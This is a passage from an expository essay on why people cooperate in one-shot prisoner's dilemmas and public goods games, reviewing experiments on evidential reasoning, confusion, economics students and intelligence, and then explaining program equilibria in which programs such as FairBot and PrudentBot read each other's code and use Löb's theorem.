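In a game of a hundred rounds, a suspicion of one in two hundred is just about enough. Kreps and colleagues go further and point out that a selfish opponent need not always defect. If you might be willing to cooperate with a tit-for-tat player, a selfish opponent gains by behaving like one, since an early defection would reveal their selfishness and end the cooperation. Two selfish players can therefore cooperate until near the end, each pretending to be more cooperative than they are.

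The argument is entirely causal. Each player cooperates because of how the other will respond later, so neither has to treat their own choice as evidence about what the other is choosing at the same time. Williams and Alchian might have behaved this way, and the late breakdown in their cooperation is consistent with it. The argument fits the children's behavior less well, because a selfish player who had worked it out would defect in the last round.

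### Do people reason from their own choice to the other's?

None of these explanations applies to a one-shot game between strangers. In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky report the experiment that comes closest to showing evidential reasoning in untrained people. Students played one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, and in some games they learned the other player's choice before making their own.

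| What the student knew | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|
| The other player had defected | 3% |
| The other player had cooperated | 16% |
| Nothing about the other's choice | 37% |

This breaks a rule that the statistician Leonard Savage called the sure-thing principle. If you would defect after learning that the other player had cooperated, and also after learning that they had defected, you should defect when you don't know which they did. If we treat the rates as describing a single group of students, at most 19% (3% plus 16%) would have cooperated in at least one of the cases where they knew the other player's choice, so at least 18% cooperated only when they didn't know it.

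Students cooperated less than half as often when they learned that the other player had cooperated. A wish to return a favour doesn't explain this drop, because students with that motive should have cooperated most often after learning this. Kindness doesn't explain it either, since a kind person has at least as much reason to help someone who has already helped them.

Evidential decision theory predicts the pattern well, because your cooperation can be evidence of the other player's cooperation only when you don't already know their choice.

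If you know nothing about how people play and consider every cooperation rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, then treating your own choice as a sample of one gives a 2/3 chance that another person chooses as you did. For an evidential theorist, this is too low to favor cooperating under the usual payoffs, where the threshold is 5/7. It equals the threshold in the children's game, and a game with a smaller temptation to defect would have a lower threshold. An evidential theorist who knew very little about other people could therefore cooperate with a stranger in some games but not in others.

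Shafir and Tversky thought that people often fail to work through the consequences of each possibility when they don't know which one is real. A student who doesn't know the other's choice may look at the whole table and see that 3 each is better than 1 each, while a student who knows it has only two numbers to compare. Shafir and Tversky didn't conclude that their students were evidential theorists. They also discuss "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if their choice could influence something it can't, without really believing that it does. Later researchers have built other models of the same pattern, including one that uses the probability rules of quantum theory.

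I think a failure to think through each possibility is at least as plausible an explanation as evidential reasoning, because it doesn't require the students to have judged how similar they were to their opponents. To find out whether such judgments matter, experimenters have to change them.

In work published in 2009, the psychologist Ilan Fischer proposed that people cooperate in a one-shot game when they think the other player is similar enough to them, and that the payoffs determine how similar is enough. Evidential decision theory gives the same threshold, but Fischer offers his theory as a description of what people do, not as advice. He manipulated how similar people thought their opponents were, and found that cooperation depended on both this perception and the game's threshold.

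We would expect this if people were approximating evidential decision theory. However, people also tend to like those who resemble them, and may trust them more. Someone willing to cooperate with anyone trustworthy would then cooperate more with similar partners, without treating their own choice as evidence of anything. Combining Fischer's method with Shafir and Tversky's would help separate these explanations. Once people know what the other player has done, perceived similarity should stop mattering if they are reasoning evidentially, but should still matter if they simply like similar people more.

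### Are cooperators confused?

People may also cooperate because they don't understand the game. Most of the evidence for this comes from public goods games, which are like a prisoner's dilemma with more players and more options. In a typical version, each of four people has 20 units of money and can put any amount into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally, so a person gets back only 0.4 of each unit they contribute. Each person therefore earns the most by contributing nothing, whatever the others do. But if everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 32 units, compared with 20 if nobody contributes.

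In public goods games, people usually contribute a good part of their money at first and less as the game goes on. In a 1995 paper, the economist James Andreoni tried to determine whether people contribute out of kindness or confusion. He found that about three-quarters of his participants were cooperative, and estimated that about half of these understood they could gain by free-riding and the other half were confused.

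Another test replaces the other players with computers. A computer can't benefit from a contribution, so people have no reason to contribute out of kindness or fairness. In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) found the same types of players whether people played with computers or with humans, including "conditional cooperators", who contribute more when others do. People who misunderstood how to maximise their income cooperated more. Answering the standard comprehension questions did not guarantee that a person understood the game.

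Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022), in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, repeated the test with 845 participants in Lausanne. Each participant stated how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the rest of the group, once when grouped with humans and once when grouped with computers that chose at random. On average, they contributed 34% of their money with humans and 30% with computers. Although they had clicked a button to confirm that they understood who was in their group, 83% contributed something with the computers. Only 7% cooperated conditionally with humans and gave nothing to computers, as the researchers would expect from someone who understood the game and cared about fairness.

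These conditional choices can't come from evidential reasoning, even when the other players are human. A participant who says how much they would contribute if the others gave a certain amount is treating the others' behaviour as known, and an evidential theorist would then contribute nothing. The experiment therefore mainly challenges explanations based on fairness.

Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, also had people choose without knowing what the others would do. They avoided recruiting students who had studied social dilemmas. Of the 616 participants, 82% contributed when grouped with computers that chose at random, although neither causal nor evidential decision theory recommends this.

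The participants then played nine rounds with other people. Contributions fell from 49% to 18% when people saw only their own earnings, and from 47% to 29% when they saw only what the others had contributed. If people were cutting back because others had disappointed them, seeing the others' contributions should have had a large effect. Burton-Chellew and Guérin conclude that most people are selfish but need time to learn how the game works. At the end of the experiment, only 25% of the participants knew that the most profitable contribution in a one-shot game doesn't depend on what others contribute. When asked about their motives, 54% of 568 participants chose making as much money as possible for themselves, and 28% chose avoiding unequal outcomes.

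### Replies to the confusion hypothesis

If confusion produces cooperation, a clear explanation should reduce cooperation. In *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023) told some participants that contributing nothing would earn them the most whatever the others did, and explained why. These participants contributed an average of 8.0 units out of 20, compared with 9.2 among those who read only the standard instructions. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and about two-thirds of those who had read the explanation were still conditional cooperators. But with only 93 participants, the experiment could not reliably detect a fall in contributions of less than about 3.8 units. It shows that many people will cooperate after reading the explanation, but it doesn't rule out a moderate effect of confusion.

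Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, gave participants more training and found that they contributed significantly more when playing with humans than with computers. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, reply that the study had no comparison group with less training, and that participants still gave a substantial amount to the computers. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, add that 74% of the trained participants in one of the two experiments still got the earlier comprehension question wrong. In *Reply to Strømland et al*, Wang and colleagues maintain that researchers should minimise confusion and not use it to explain cooperation.

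Giving to a computer may not always be a sign of confusion, either. Nielsen, Thielmann and colleagues (2021), in *Kindly Confused*, found that "social" variables could predict how much people cooperated with computers. *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma* reports that people in a prisoner's dilemma treated a computer much as they treated a human, but defected 16% more often against a roulette wheel than against a human. They may have responded to the computer as if it were a person. But the experimenters hadn't told them how the computer made its choices, whereas the Lausanne participants knew that theirs chose at random.

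Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin accept that an instinct for cooperation could misfire when people play with computers. But they point out that it could also misfire in a one-shot game with strangers, which is just as unnatural. If so, people's choices in the laboratory still wouldn't reveal what they value.

Confusion probably accounts for much of the cooperation in public goods games, but not all of it. It may matter less in a two-player prisoner's dilemma, where a participant only has to read four outcomes from a table. Shafir and Tversky's students seem to have understood the payoffs when they knew the other player's choice, because nearly all of them defected.

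### What a choice can't show about its reason

Seeing someone cooperate once tells us very little about why they did it. Changing what the player knows, or whom they play, rules out some reasons:

| Why the player cooperates | Knows the other has cooperated | Doesn't know the other's choice | Plays a computer that chooses at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| To return or invite kindness | Cooperates | Cooperates if they expect kindness | Defects |
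| They care about the other's payoff | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| They think it pays to match the other's choice | Cooperates | Cooperates if they expect cooperation | Cooperates if they expect cooperation |
| They treat their choice as evidence about a similar player's | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
| They believe their choice influences the other's | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |

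Someone who reasons evidentially makes the same choices in all three cases as someone who wrongly believes that they can influence the other player. The person with the wrong belief may still be applying causal decision theory correctly, while the evidential reasoner may have no false beliefs about the game.

This mistake may be common. Strømland and colleagues suggest that some people in public goods games think their contribution can affect others' contributions in the same round, perhaps because they imagine the players choosing in turn. In *The effect of attachment and environmental manipulations on cooperative behavior*, some participants told interviewers they had thought they could influence a human partner but not a computer. They were playing a repeated game, where a player can influence a human partner's later choices. Someone who carried this belief over to a one-shot game would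 look like an evidential decision theorist, and an experimenter would have to ask about their beliefs to tell the difference.

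## People who have studied the theory or reason more

If cooperation depended on understanding decision theory, people who had studied it should cooperate more than people who hadn't. But most people who study the prisoner's dilemma learn the case for defecting, and few learn the case for cooperating with someone who reasons as they do.

### Hofstadter's letters

In 1983, Douglas Hofstadter wrote to twenty friends and asked each of them to make a single choice, cooperate or defect, that would apply against all nineteen others in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each would get $57 if they all cooperated and $19 if they all defected, while a lone defector would get $95. In the letter, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985), he told them to make as much money for themselves as they could, without trying to beat the others, and to consult nobody. The friends included Robert Axelrod,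 Daniel Dennett and the puzzle writer Martin Gardner.

Fourteen friends defected and got $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15 each. The average was $34.60, well short of the $57 each would have got if all twenty had cooperated.

Hofstadter had expected most of them to cooperate, and he argued for cooperation by analogy with long division. Two schoolchildren in different states who correctly divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, although neither influences the other. Likewise, if reasoning settles whether to cooperate, it settles it the same way for everyone who reasons correctly. They will therefore all make the same choice, and they should cooperate because each gets $57 if everyone cooperates and $19 if everyone defects.

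Hofstadter thought the argument still held if the other players' answers were already in sealed envelopes. A child who corrects her answer from 49 to 39 changes only her belief about what the other children wrote. He also checked whether players should choose at random. If two players each cooperate with probability *p*, each can expect a payoff of 1 + 3*p* − *p*², which is highest when *p* is 1.

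The argument works only if the players have common knowledge that they are all rational, and Hofstadter called such players superrational. According to the essay *Hofstadter's Superrationality*, his argument contains the core insight of timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory.

Several of the defectors gave the dominance argument. Sidney Nagel lost sleep because he wanted to cooperate but couldn't justify it when his choice wouldn't affect anyone else's. The game reminded Gardner of Newcomb's problem, and he defected with regret, not knowing what was rational. Scott Buresh came closest to Hofstadter's reasoning. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, assumed that he was typical, and predicted six or seven cooperators. But he treated that number as fixed, and for any fixed number of cooperators, defecting pays more.

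The cooperators whose reasons Hofstadter reports didn't use his argument either. One tossed a coin. Dennett said he would rather be the person who bought the Brooklyn Bridge than the one who sold it. Charles Brenner didn't want to be recorded in an international journal as a defector.

The result is weak evidence about whether people act on an argument they know, because Hofstadter left his argument out of the letter. He later wished he had at least stressed that all the players were rational and that all of them were being told so. The experiment does show that clever people rarely think of the superrational argument on their own, or rarely accept it if they do. Hearing it may not be enough either, since Bob Wolf, a mathematician who specialised in logic, argued with Hofstadter about the letters at length and still favoured defecting.

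An evidential decision theorist who foresaw the result, and considered themselves a typical member of the group, would also have defected. Each defector's choice matched those of 13 of the other 19 players (68%), while each cooperator's matched only 5 (26%). With these rates, the sum in the evidential condition for cooperating given earlier is about 3.5, short of the 5 needed. Hofstadter's friends were all clever, but their choices weren't linked closely enough to meet that condition.

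### Readers who had seen the argument

Wolf's stubbornness led Hofstadter to think that cleverness could make cooperation harder. Wolf had invented a game in which twenty people each sit in front of a button, and anyone who presses it gets $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, holding back is the best choice if everyone else holds back. Wolf said he would press anyway, even if the others were all logicians.

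Hofstadter described how a small doubt could lead someone to press. You suspect that one of the others may waver, which makes you waver too. You then realise that they are probably all wavering for the same reason, so pressing looks sensible. If the others decide independently, pressing pays more on average once each has about a 12% chance of pressing. Hofstadter thought a group of friendly but slow thinkers might do better than a group of logicians, because sharp reasoners see the danger sooner.

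He also gave readers of his *Scientific American* column a chance to act on the superrational argument by announcing a lottery with a prize of $1,000,000 divided by the number of entries. Readers could claim as many entries as they liked on one postcard. In the same column, he explained that superrational players facing a similar puzzle would each roll a many-sided die and enter only if a particular side came up. Hofstadter guessed that 10,000 people had read the column carefully. If they had all rolled a die with the ideal number of sides, about 6,667, he would have received one or two entries.

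More than 2,000 postcards and letters arrived. Of these, 1,133 were for a single entry, but 14 were for a googolplex, a number with far more digits than there are atoms in the universe, so the prize was effectively zero.

This comes closer to testing whether people act on an argument they have read. But one greedy entrant can wipe out the prize, so the outcome doesn't show how many readers accepted the argument. A few readers wrote to say that they had rolled a die and lost. If Hofstadter's guess about his readership was right, around 8,000 careful readers sent in no entry, and their reasons are unknown.

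### Economics students

Economics courses give researchers a much larger group of people who have studied the prisoner's dilemma. In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) had students meet in groups of three, and each student then played once with each of the other two. If both players cooperated, they got $2 each, and if both defected, they got $1 each. If only one defected, the defector got $3 and the cooperator got nothing. The researchers explained the game thoroughly and checked afterwards that the students had understood it. They also added a random amount to each student's total payment so that nobody could work out what the others had done.

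Some groups could make unenforceable promises to cooperate. The others could talk for up to 10 or 30 minutes but couldn't make promises about the game. In a separate questionnaire, the researchers asked students what they would do if they were certain of their partner's choice.

| Share who defected | Economics students | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| All games | 60.4% | 38.8% |
| Games with promises | 28.6% | 25.9% |
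| Games without promises | 71.8% | 47.3% |
| Questionnaire: partner certain to cooperate | 58% | 34% |
| Questionnaire: partner certain to defect | 97% | 88% |

Men defected more than women, and the economics students may have included more men. After allowing for this and other differences, Frank and colleagues still estimated that economics majors were 17 percentage points more likely to defect than other students.

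In this game, the average payoff in a randomly matched group is $1 plus the share of people who cooperate. Without promises, economics majors playing only each other would average $1.28, and other students would average $1.53. With promises, the economics majors would average $1.71, even though the dominance argument applies just as much after a promise.

In the questionnaire, both groups said they would cooperate more with someone who was certain to cooperate than they did in the real games without promises. That looks more like returning a favour than evidential reasoning, which would lead people to cooperate less once they knew that the other player had cooperated, as Shafir and Tversky's students did. But the questionnaire was hypothetical, and people may be more generous when no money is at stake.

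Economics students might also defect because they expect others to. *The games economists play* (Gerlach, 2017) tested this with a different game, in which one player divided £12 with another and a third could pay to overrule the division. Economics students offered £2.83 on average, compared with about £4.80 for students of arts and sciences. The students had similar ideas of what was fair, but economics students expected others to offer less, which helped to explain their own low offers. Such expectations can't fully explain the prisoner's dilemma results, because in the questionnaire, economics students were more willing than others to exploit someone they knew would cooperate.

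### Teaching or self-selection

Selfish people may be more likely to choose economics. Frank and colleagues compared students at different stages of their degrees to find out whether the teaching matters. In games without promises, 54% of the younger non-economists defected, compared with 40% of the older ones. Among economics majors, the figure hardly changed, from 74% to 70%. This could mean that economics teaching cancels out a tendency to become more cooperative with age. But the older and younger majors were different people and may have differed from the start.

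The researchers also followed students through three courses for a semester, but measured their honesty rather than their play in the prisoner's dilemma. They asked, for example, how likely students would be to return a lost envelope containing $100. More students' answers became less honest over the semester in a microeconomics course that emphasised the prisoner's dilemma than in one taught by a specialist in Maoist China's economic development. The shift was smallest in an astronomy course.

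Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996), in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*, objected that students who admit they would keep the money may just be more candid than the others. They also pointed out that economics courses teach students how trade can benefit both sides. When they repeated the survey in four courses (two in economics, one in biology and one in psychology), they found no consistent change in the economics students' answers.

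They then tested students with real money by leaving 64 unsealed, stamped envelopes in classrooms, each containing ten $1 bills. They left half before economics classes and half before other classes. Finders mailed back 56% of the envelopes from economics classes and 31% of the others. With only 32 envelopes in each group, the difference was significant only at the 10% level. Returning an envelope also isn't a move in a prisoner's dilemma, because the finder's payoff doesn't depend on anyone else's choice. The experiment is better evidence that economics students aren't generally dishonest than that they would cooperate in such a game.

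In *Does Economics Make you Selfish?*, Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues (2019) tested students in four intermediate microeconomics classes and a nutrition class before and after the course. They measured generosity and reciprocity with two games played for money. In one, a player decides how much to give away, and in the other, how much to entrust to someone else. The economics courses had no discernible effect on selfishness or on how selfish students expected others to be. Girardi (2024), in *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?*, reports that the economics students were already slightly less generous when the semester began. Self-selection explains that difference, but the study leaves open whether the courses would have changed play in a prisoner's dilemma.

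Studies of charitable giving have mostly had similar results. According to the review in *The rapid evolution of homo economicus* (Ifcher and Zarghamee, 2018), Frey and Meier found that economics students gave less from the start and that the teaching had no effect. Bauman and Rose also found no effect of teaching on economics majors, but they did find one on students in other majors who took economics courses.

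### A lesson in defecting

Ifcher and Zarghamee also ran the most direct test of what happens when people learn a theory of choice. Each of their 276 students played several games, including a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, then read a short lesson on a computer and played again. The computer chose the lesson at random, which rules out self-selection. One lesson explained that players are self-interested and should look for the choice that pays them most, and applied this to the prisoner's dilemma. A control lesson only explained how economists describe games.

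The defection rate rose from 59% to about 82% after the lesson in self-interest, and from 63% to about 74% after the control lesson. The difference between the two increases was only marginally significant overall but clearly significant among students who answered the comprehension questions correctly. A third lesson, on how people actually play such games, had almost no effect.

The effect may have been temporary, since the students played again straight after the lesson. Some may also have done what they thought the experimenters wanted, because the lesson's heading described it as an explanation of how to play.

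Any students in these studies who had learned about the prisoner's dilemma had learned that defection is dominant. Causal decision theory recommends defection for the same reason, so a student who defects more after such a lesson may have understood it well. The studies therefore test the effect of learning one line of reasoning, not decision theory in general. They are evidence against the idea that studying any kind of rational choice theory makes people more cooperative, but not against the idea that learning evidential or functional decision theory would.

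No one seems to have taught people evidential or functional decision theory and then measured how they play. Some researchers have looked for similar reasoning in people who haven't studied these theories. People tend to assume that others are like them, which psychologists call social projection, and this might explain some cooperation in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. Berger (2018), in *Co-action equilibrium fails to predict choices in mixed-strategy settings*, looked for social projection in a different one-shot game and found no evidence of it.

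Ifcher and Zarghamee's design could be adapted to test whether students who are taught evidential reasoning apply it in the prisoner's dilemma. An experimenter could have some students read a lesson in evidential reasoning and others a lesson in dominance, and tell each student which lesson their partner had read. A rise in cooperation after the evidential lesson wouldn't show that students were applying the theory, since they might take the lesson as a request to be nice. If they were applying it, they should cooperate mainly with partners who had read the same lesson, and defect once they knew what their partner had chosen.

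### Intelligence in repeated games

People can also reason well without having studied any theory of choice. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, gave students an intelligence test and then, without telling them why, put high scorers in some sessions and low scorers in others. None had taken a course in game theory. They played repeated prisoner's dilemmas for 45 minutes, with a new partner for each game and a 3/4 chance after each round that the game would continue. If both players cooperated, each got 48 points, and if both defected, each got 25. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator got 12.

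The two groups cooperated about equally often at first. The high scorers' cooperation rate then climbed to between 80% and 90%, while the low scorers' stayed at about 40%.

The main reason was that low scorers more often defected just after both players had cooperated. This is usually a mistake. Against a partner playing Grim, a defection gains 2 points immediately but loses an average of 69 points in later rounds. Proto and colleagues compare these lapses to what psychologists call goal neglect, in which someone can state a rule but fails to apply it.

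Small differences in how often people lapse can add up. Suppose two players start by cooperating and each has a 2% chance of lapsing after any round of mutual cooperation. They have an 89% chance of finishing a four-round game, the average length here, without a lapse. With a 10% chance of lapsing, this falls to 53%. People who often meet defectors may then stop trying to cooperate. Proto and colleagues estimated that by the last five games, 44% of the low scorers were always defecting, compared with fewer than 5% of the high scorers. High scorers also played faster and so got more practice, but a gap remained after the researchers allowed for this.

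Two further results support this explanation. In a game where nobody could gain by departing from mutual cooperation, the two groups cooperated about equally well. When the researchers mixed high and low scorers in the same sessions, cooperation rose over time in both groups. Low scorers therefore did better in mixed sessions, perhaps because they learned from the high scorers' consistent play that cooperation was worthwhile.

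The intelligent players were better at learning which choices earned more and at sticking to them. They weren't simply nicer, since both groups cooperated little when the chance of another round was only 1/2, apart from one unusual session of intelligent players. In the first round they cooperated no more than the others, so they didn't begin by reasoning their way to cooperation. Their reason to cooperate was causal, and the results give no evidence that intelligence makes people cooperate in one-shot games.

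Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, found that people cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma when they knew each other's intelligence scores, because the more intelligent players had less trust in partners with lower scores.

### Time to think

In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people contributed more to a four-person public goods game when they had to decide quickly. Rand proposed that people carry habits of cooperation from daily life into the laboratory, where thinking can override them. If so, reasoning more would make people cooperate less in one-shot games, even if they had never studied economics.

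The effect did not replicate in other laboratories. *Registered Replication Report* (2017) combines 21 replications, in which researchers assigned people at random to decide quickly or to wait before deciding. People under time pressure contributed 0.37 percentage points less than the others; in the original data, the same calculation gives 8.6 points more.

The original researchers excluded everyone who broke the time limits. When the replicators did the same, people under time pressure contributed 10.4 points more. But this excluded 66% of the people told to hurry and only 8% of those told to wait, so the remaining groups were no longer alike. If people who naturally decide quickly also tend to contribute more, the groups would differ even if time pressure changed nobody's choice.

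## Programs that read each other's code

Two people can't inspect each other's reasoning before a one-shot game, even if they accept the same decision theory, but two computer programs can come much closer to doing so if each receives the other's source code before choosing. Their programmers can then supply any understanding of decision theory that cooperation requires.

Game theorists study a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program instead of choosing to cooperate or defect. The two programs read each other's code and then make the moves. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a "program equilibrium" if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

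### Cooperating with exact copies

The simplest cooperative program compares the opponent's code with its own, cooperates if they are identical, and otherwise defects. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described such a program in the 1980s, and Tennenholtz later showed that two copies form an equilibrium. If both players submit CliqueBot, they get 3 each. A player who switches to a program with different code gets at most 1, because the opponent's CliqueBot defects.

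CliqueBot never cooperates with a defector, but it is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two such programs will defect against each other if they differ only in a comment, which has no effect on what a program does. Two players who both want to cooperate would have to agree on the exact text beforehand. They could give their programs a list of acceptable partners, but someone would still have to work out in advance which programs belong on it.

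Looking at what the opponent's program does, for example by running it, seems more sensible. But if both programs start by running each other, neither ever finishes.

### Cooperating on proof

Barasz and colleagues study an alternative to running the opponent's program. FairBot looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if there is one, and otherwise defects. Such proofs are possible because a claim about what a program does can be translated into a claim about whole numbers, which may be provable from the standard axioms of arithmetic. As long as the axioms don't prove anything false, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

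FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will, so when two FairBots play each other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent. Vladimir Slepnev showed that they cooperate, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

Löb's theorem applies to formal systems that can reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove, for some statement, "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", then it can also prove the statement itself. The system can therefore prove this conditional only for statements that it can prove anyway. This is surprising, because one would expect a trustworthy system to be able to prove the conditional for every statement, including false ones.

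Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The argument has five steps:

1. If A has a proof, the second FairBot finds it and cooperates, so B is true. Likewise, if B has a proof, A is true.
2. So if A and B both have proofs, both are true.
3. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can prove each part separately. So if "A and B" has a proof, "A and B" is true.
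4. The axioms of arithmetic are enough to prove step 3, so by Löb's theorem they are also enough to prove "A and B".
5. Both FairBots therefore find the proofs they need, and both cooperate.

The same argument can't show that they defect, because FairBot doesn't act on proofs that its opponent will defect. It defects only when it fails to find a proof that its opponent will cooperate.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) explain in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* how Löb's theorem avoids an endless chain of proofs about proofs. The theorem's proof uses a sentence that refers to itself, which here amounts to "if this sentence can be verified, the programs will cooperate". If the programs could verify the sentence, they could also verify that they will both cooperate, and so they would cooperate. That is what the sentence states, so it is true. This reasoning also verifies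 the sentence, so the programs do cooperate.

Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages and use somewhat different axioms. FairBot's cooperation is robust because it doesn't require identical code and no opponent can exploit it.

### Why PrudentBot also checks a third program

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and gets 3 when it could safely have defected and got 5. Barasz and colleagues argue against seeing this as a virtue, because many things in the world could count as unconditional cooperators and people readily take advantage of them. In their example, you have a cold and are deciding whether to stay at home. The virus "cooperates" with you by not mutating into something that would put you in hospital, but you wouldn't go out and infect your friends in return.

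PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot fails the second check, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets a payoff of 5. FairBot and other PrudentBots pass both checks, so PrudentBot cooperates with them.

PrudentBot needs the check against DefectBot, or something like it. Barasz and colleagues prove that a program of this kind can't both cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot if it considers only how the opponent will play against it. When a program and FairBot provably cooperate, FairBot's cooperation is as provable as CooperateBot's. The two differ only in how they would play against other programs, so a program that ignores this difference has to treat them alike.

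PrudentBot also needs an extra axiom for this check. To prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, it has to prove that FairBot's search fails, meaning that there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. If the axioms of arithmetic were inconsistent, they would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. The extra axiom therefore states that they are consistent, which Kurt Gödel showed they can't prove themselves. Without it, PrudentBot wouldn't cooperate with its own copy.

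PrudentBot comes close to theory-based cooperation, because it tests whether the opponent's cooperation depends on how the other player behaves. But the test is indirect and can give the wrong result. A program called JustBot cooperates with anything that provably cooperates with FairBot, regardless of how that program treats JustBot. A program that cooperated with FairBot and defected against JustBot would therefore get 5 from JustBot. PrudentBot gets only 3, because JustBot passes both of PrudentBot's checks and so PrudentBot cooperates with it.

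No program does best against every opponent, since someone can always write an opponent that punishes an arbitrary feature of the program's code. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against PrudentBot.

### The benefit of the doubt

Critch and colleagues limit the length of the proofs that their programs can look for, so that every search ends. They call their version of FairBot DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". The reverse program is CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection". CUPOD never defects against a cooperator, because it defects only after proving that its opponent will defect.

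The limit on proof length can change the result. Against DefectBot, a CUPOD that searches proofs of up to ten characters finds no proof that DefectBot defects, so it cooperates and gets a payoff of 0. A CUPOD that searches proofs of up to a billion characters finds one and defects.

If the limit is large, two copies of CUPOD seem sure to cooperate. Each defects only if it proves that the other will defect, which requires proving that the other has found a proof that the first will defect, and so on. A proof that followed this chain would never end, so both searches seem bound to fail, and a copy whose search fails cooperates.

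If a program cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, two copies of it will defect against each other. If there is a short enough proof that both copies defect, both find it and defect, so the statement is true. This is the condition that Löb's theorem requires, and a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length guarantees a short enough proof when the limit is large. The two copies therefore get 1 each, while two DUPOCs, which defect unless they find a proof that the other will cooperate, get 3 each. In both cases the searches succeed, so the programs never use their default moves.

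Experts find these results hard to predict. At several talks, Critch and colleagues asked a total of about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two DUPOCs would do. After discussing it in small groups for about five minutes, around 95% wrongly guessed that the search would fail and the programs would defect.

Critch and colleagues also described a program called DIMCID, which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and wrongly gave its game against CooperateBot as an easy example of mutual cooperation. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that DIMCID defects against every opponent once its limit is large enough. In logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false, so a proof that DIMCID defects would also prove "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent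 defects", which would make DIMCID defect. Löb's theorem then implies that it does defect.

Duclaux and colleagues also worked out what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD, which Critch and colleagues had left open. In the proof system they use, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and gets 5 while CUPOD gets 0.

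When both of PrudentBot's checks have the same length limit, whether it cooperates with a copy of itself depends on an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs of consistency must be.

### Running the other program

Caspar Oesterheld found a way for programs to run each other without looping forever. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives his program in three lines of pseudocode. With a small probability *e*, such as 1%, it cooperates. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program to see how that program would play against it, and copies the move.

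When two copies meet, each simulates the other, which may simulate the first again, and so on. At every level, the program has a 1% chance of cooperating without running a simulation, which ends the chain after 99 simulations on average. Each earlier program in the chain then copies the move of the program it simulated, so two copies always cooperate.

Suppose you choose a program to play against this one. A program that always defects gets 5 with probability *e* and 1 otherwise, for an average of 5*e* + (1 − *e*), or 1 + 4*e*. A program that always cooperates gets 3, so constant defection does better only if *e* is above 1/2. A program that chooses at random may make a different move in the simulation than in the real game, and the best such program gets slightly more than 3 if *e* is above 1/3. When *e* is 1%, neither kind of program beats cooperation, and a constant defector averages only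 1.04.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) compares this method to a repeated game, in which each simulation corresponds to an earlier round. The limit of 1/2 on *e* matches the earlier result for the Grim strategy, where cooperation required at least a 1/2 chance of another round. The method doesn't work well with more than two players, because a program that starts several simulations may never finish.

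Oesterheld's program is slightly exploitable because it cooperates with DefectBot 1% of the time. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) adapts PrudentBot to allow for this occasional cooperation by requiring only that an opponent be very likely to defect against DefectBot.

The table gives each program's average payoff, assuming unlimited searches for proofs:

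| Program | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against an exact copy | Against a copy with a changed comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| CUPOD | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Oesterheld's program, with *e* at 1% | 3 | 0.99 | 3 | 3 |

### How much the programmer has to know

CliqueBot's programmer only has to see that the other player would lose by switching to a different program. Evidential, causal and functional decision theorists can all accept this ordinary argument about incentives.

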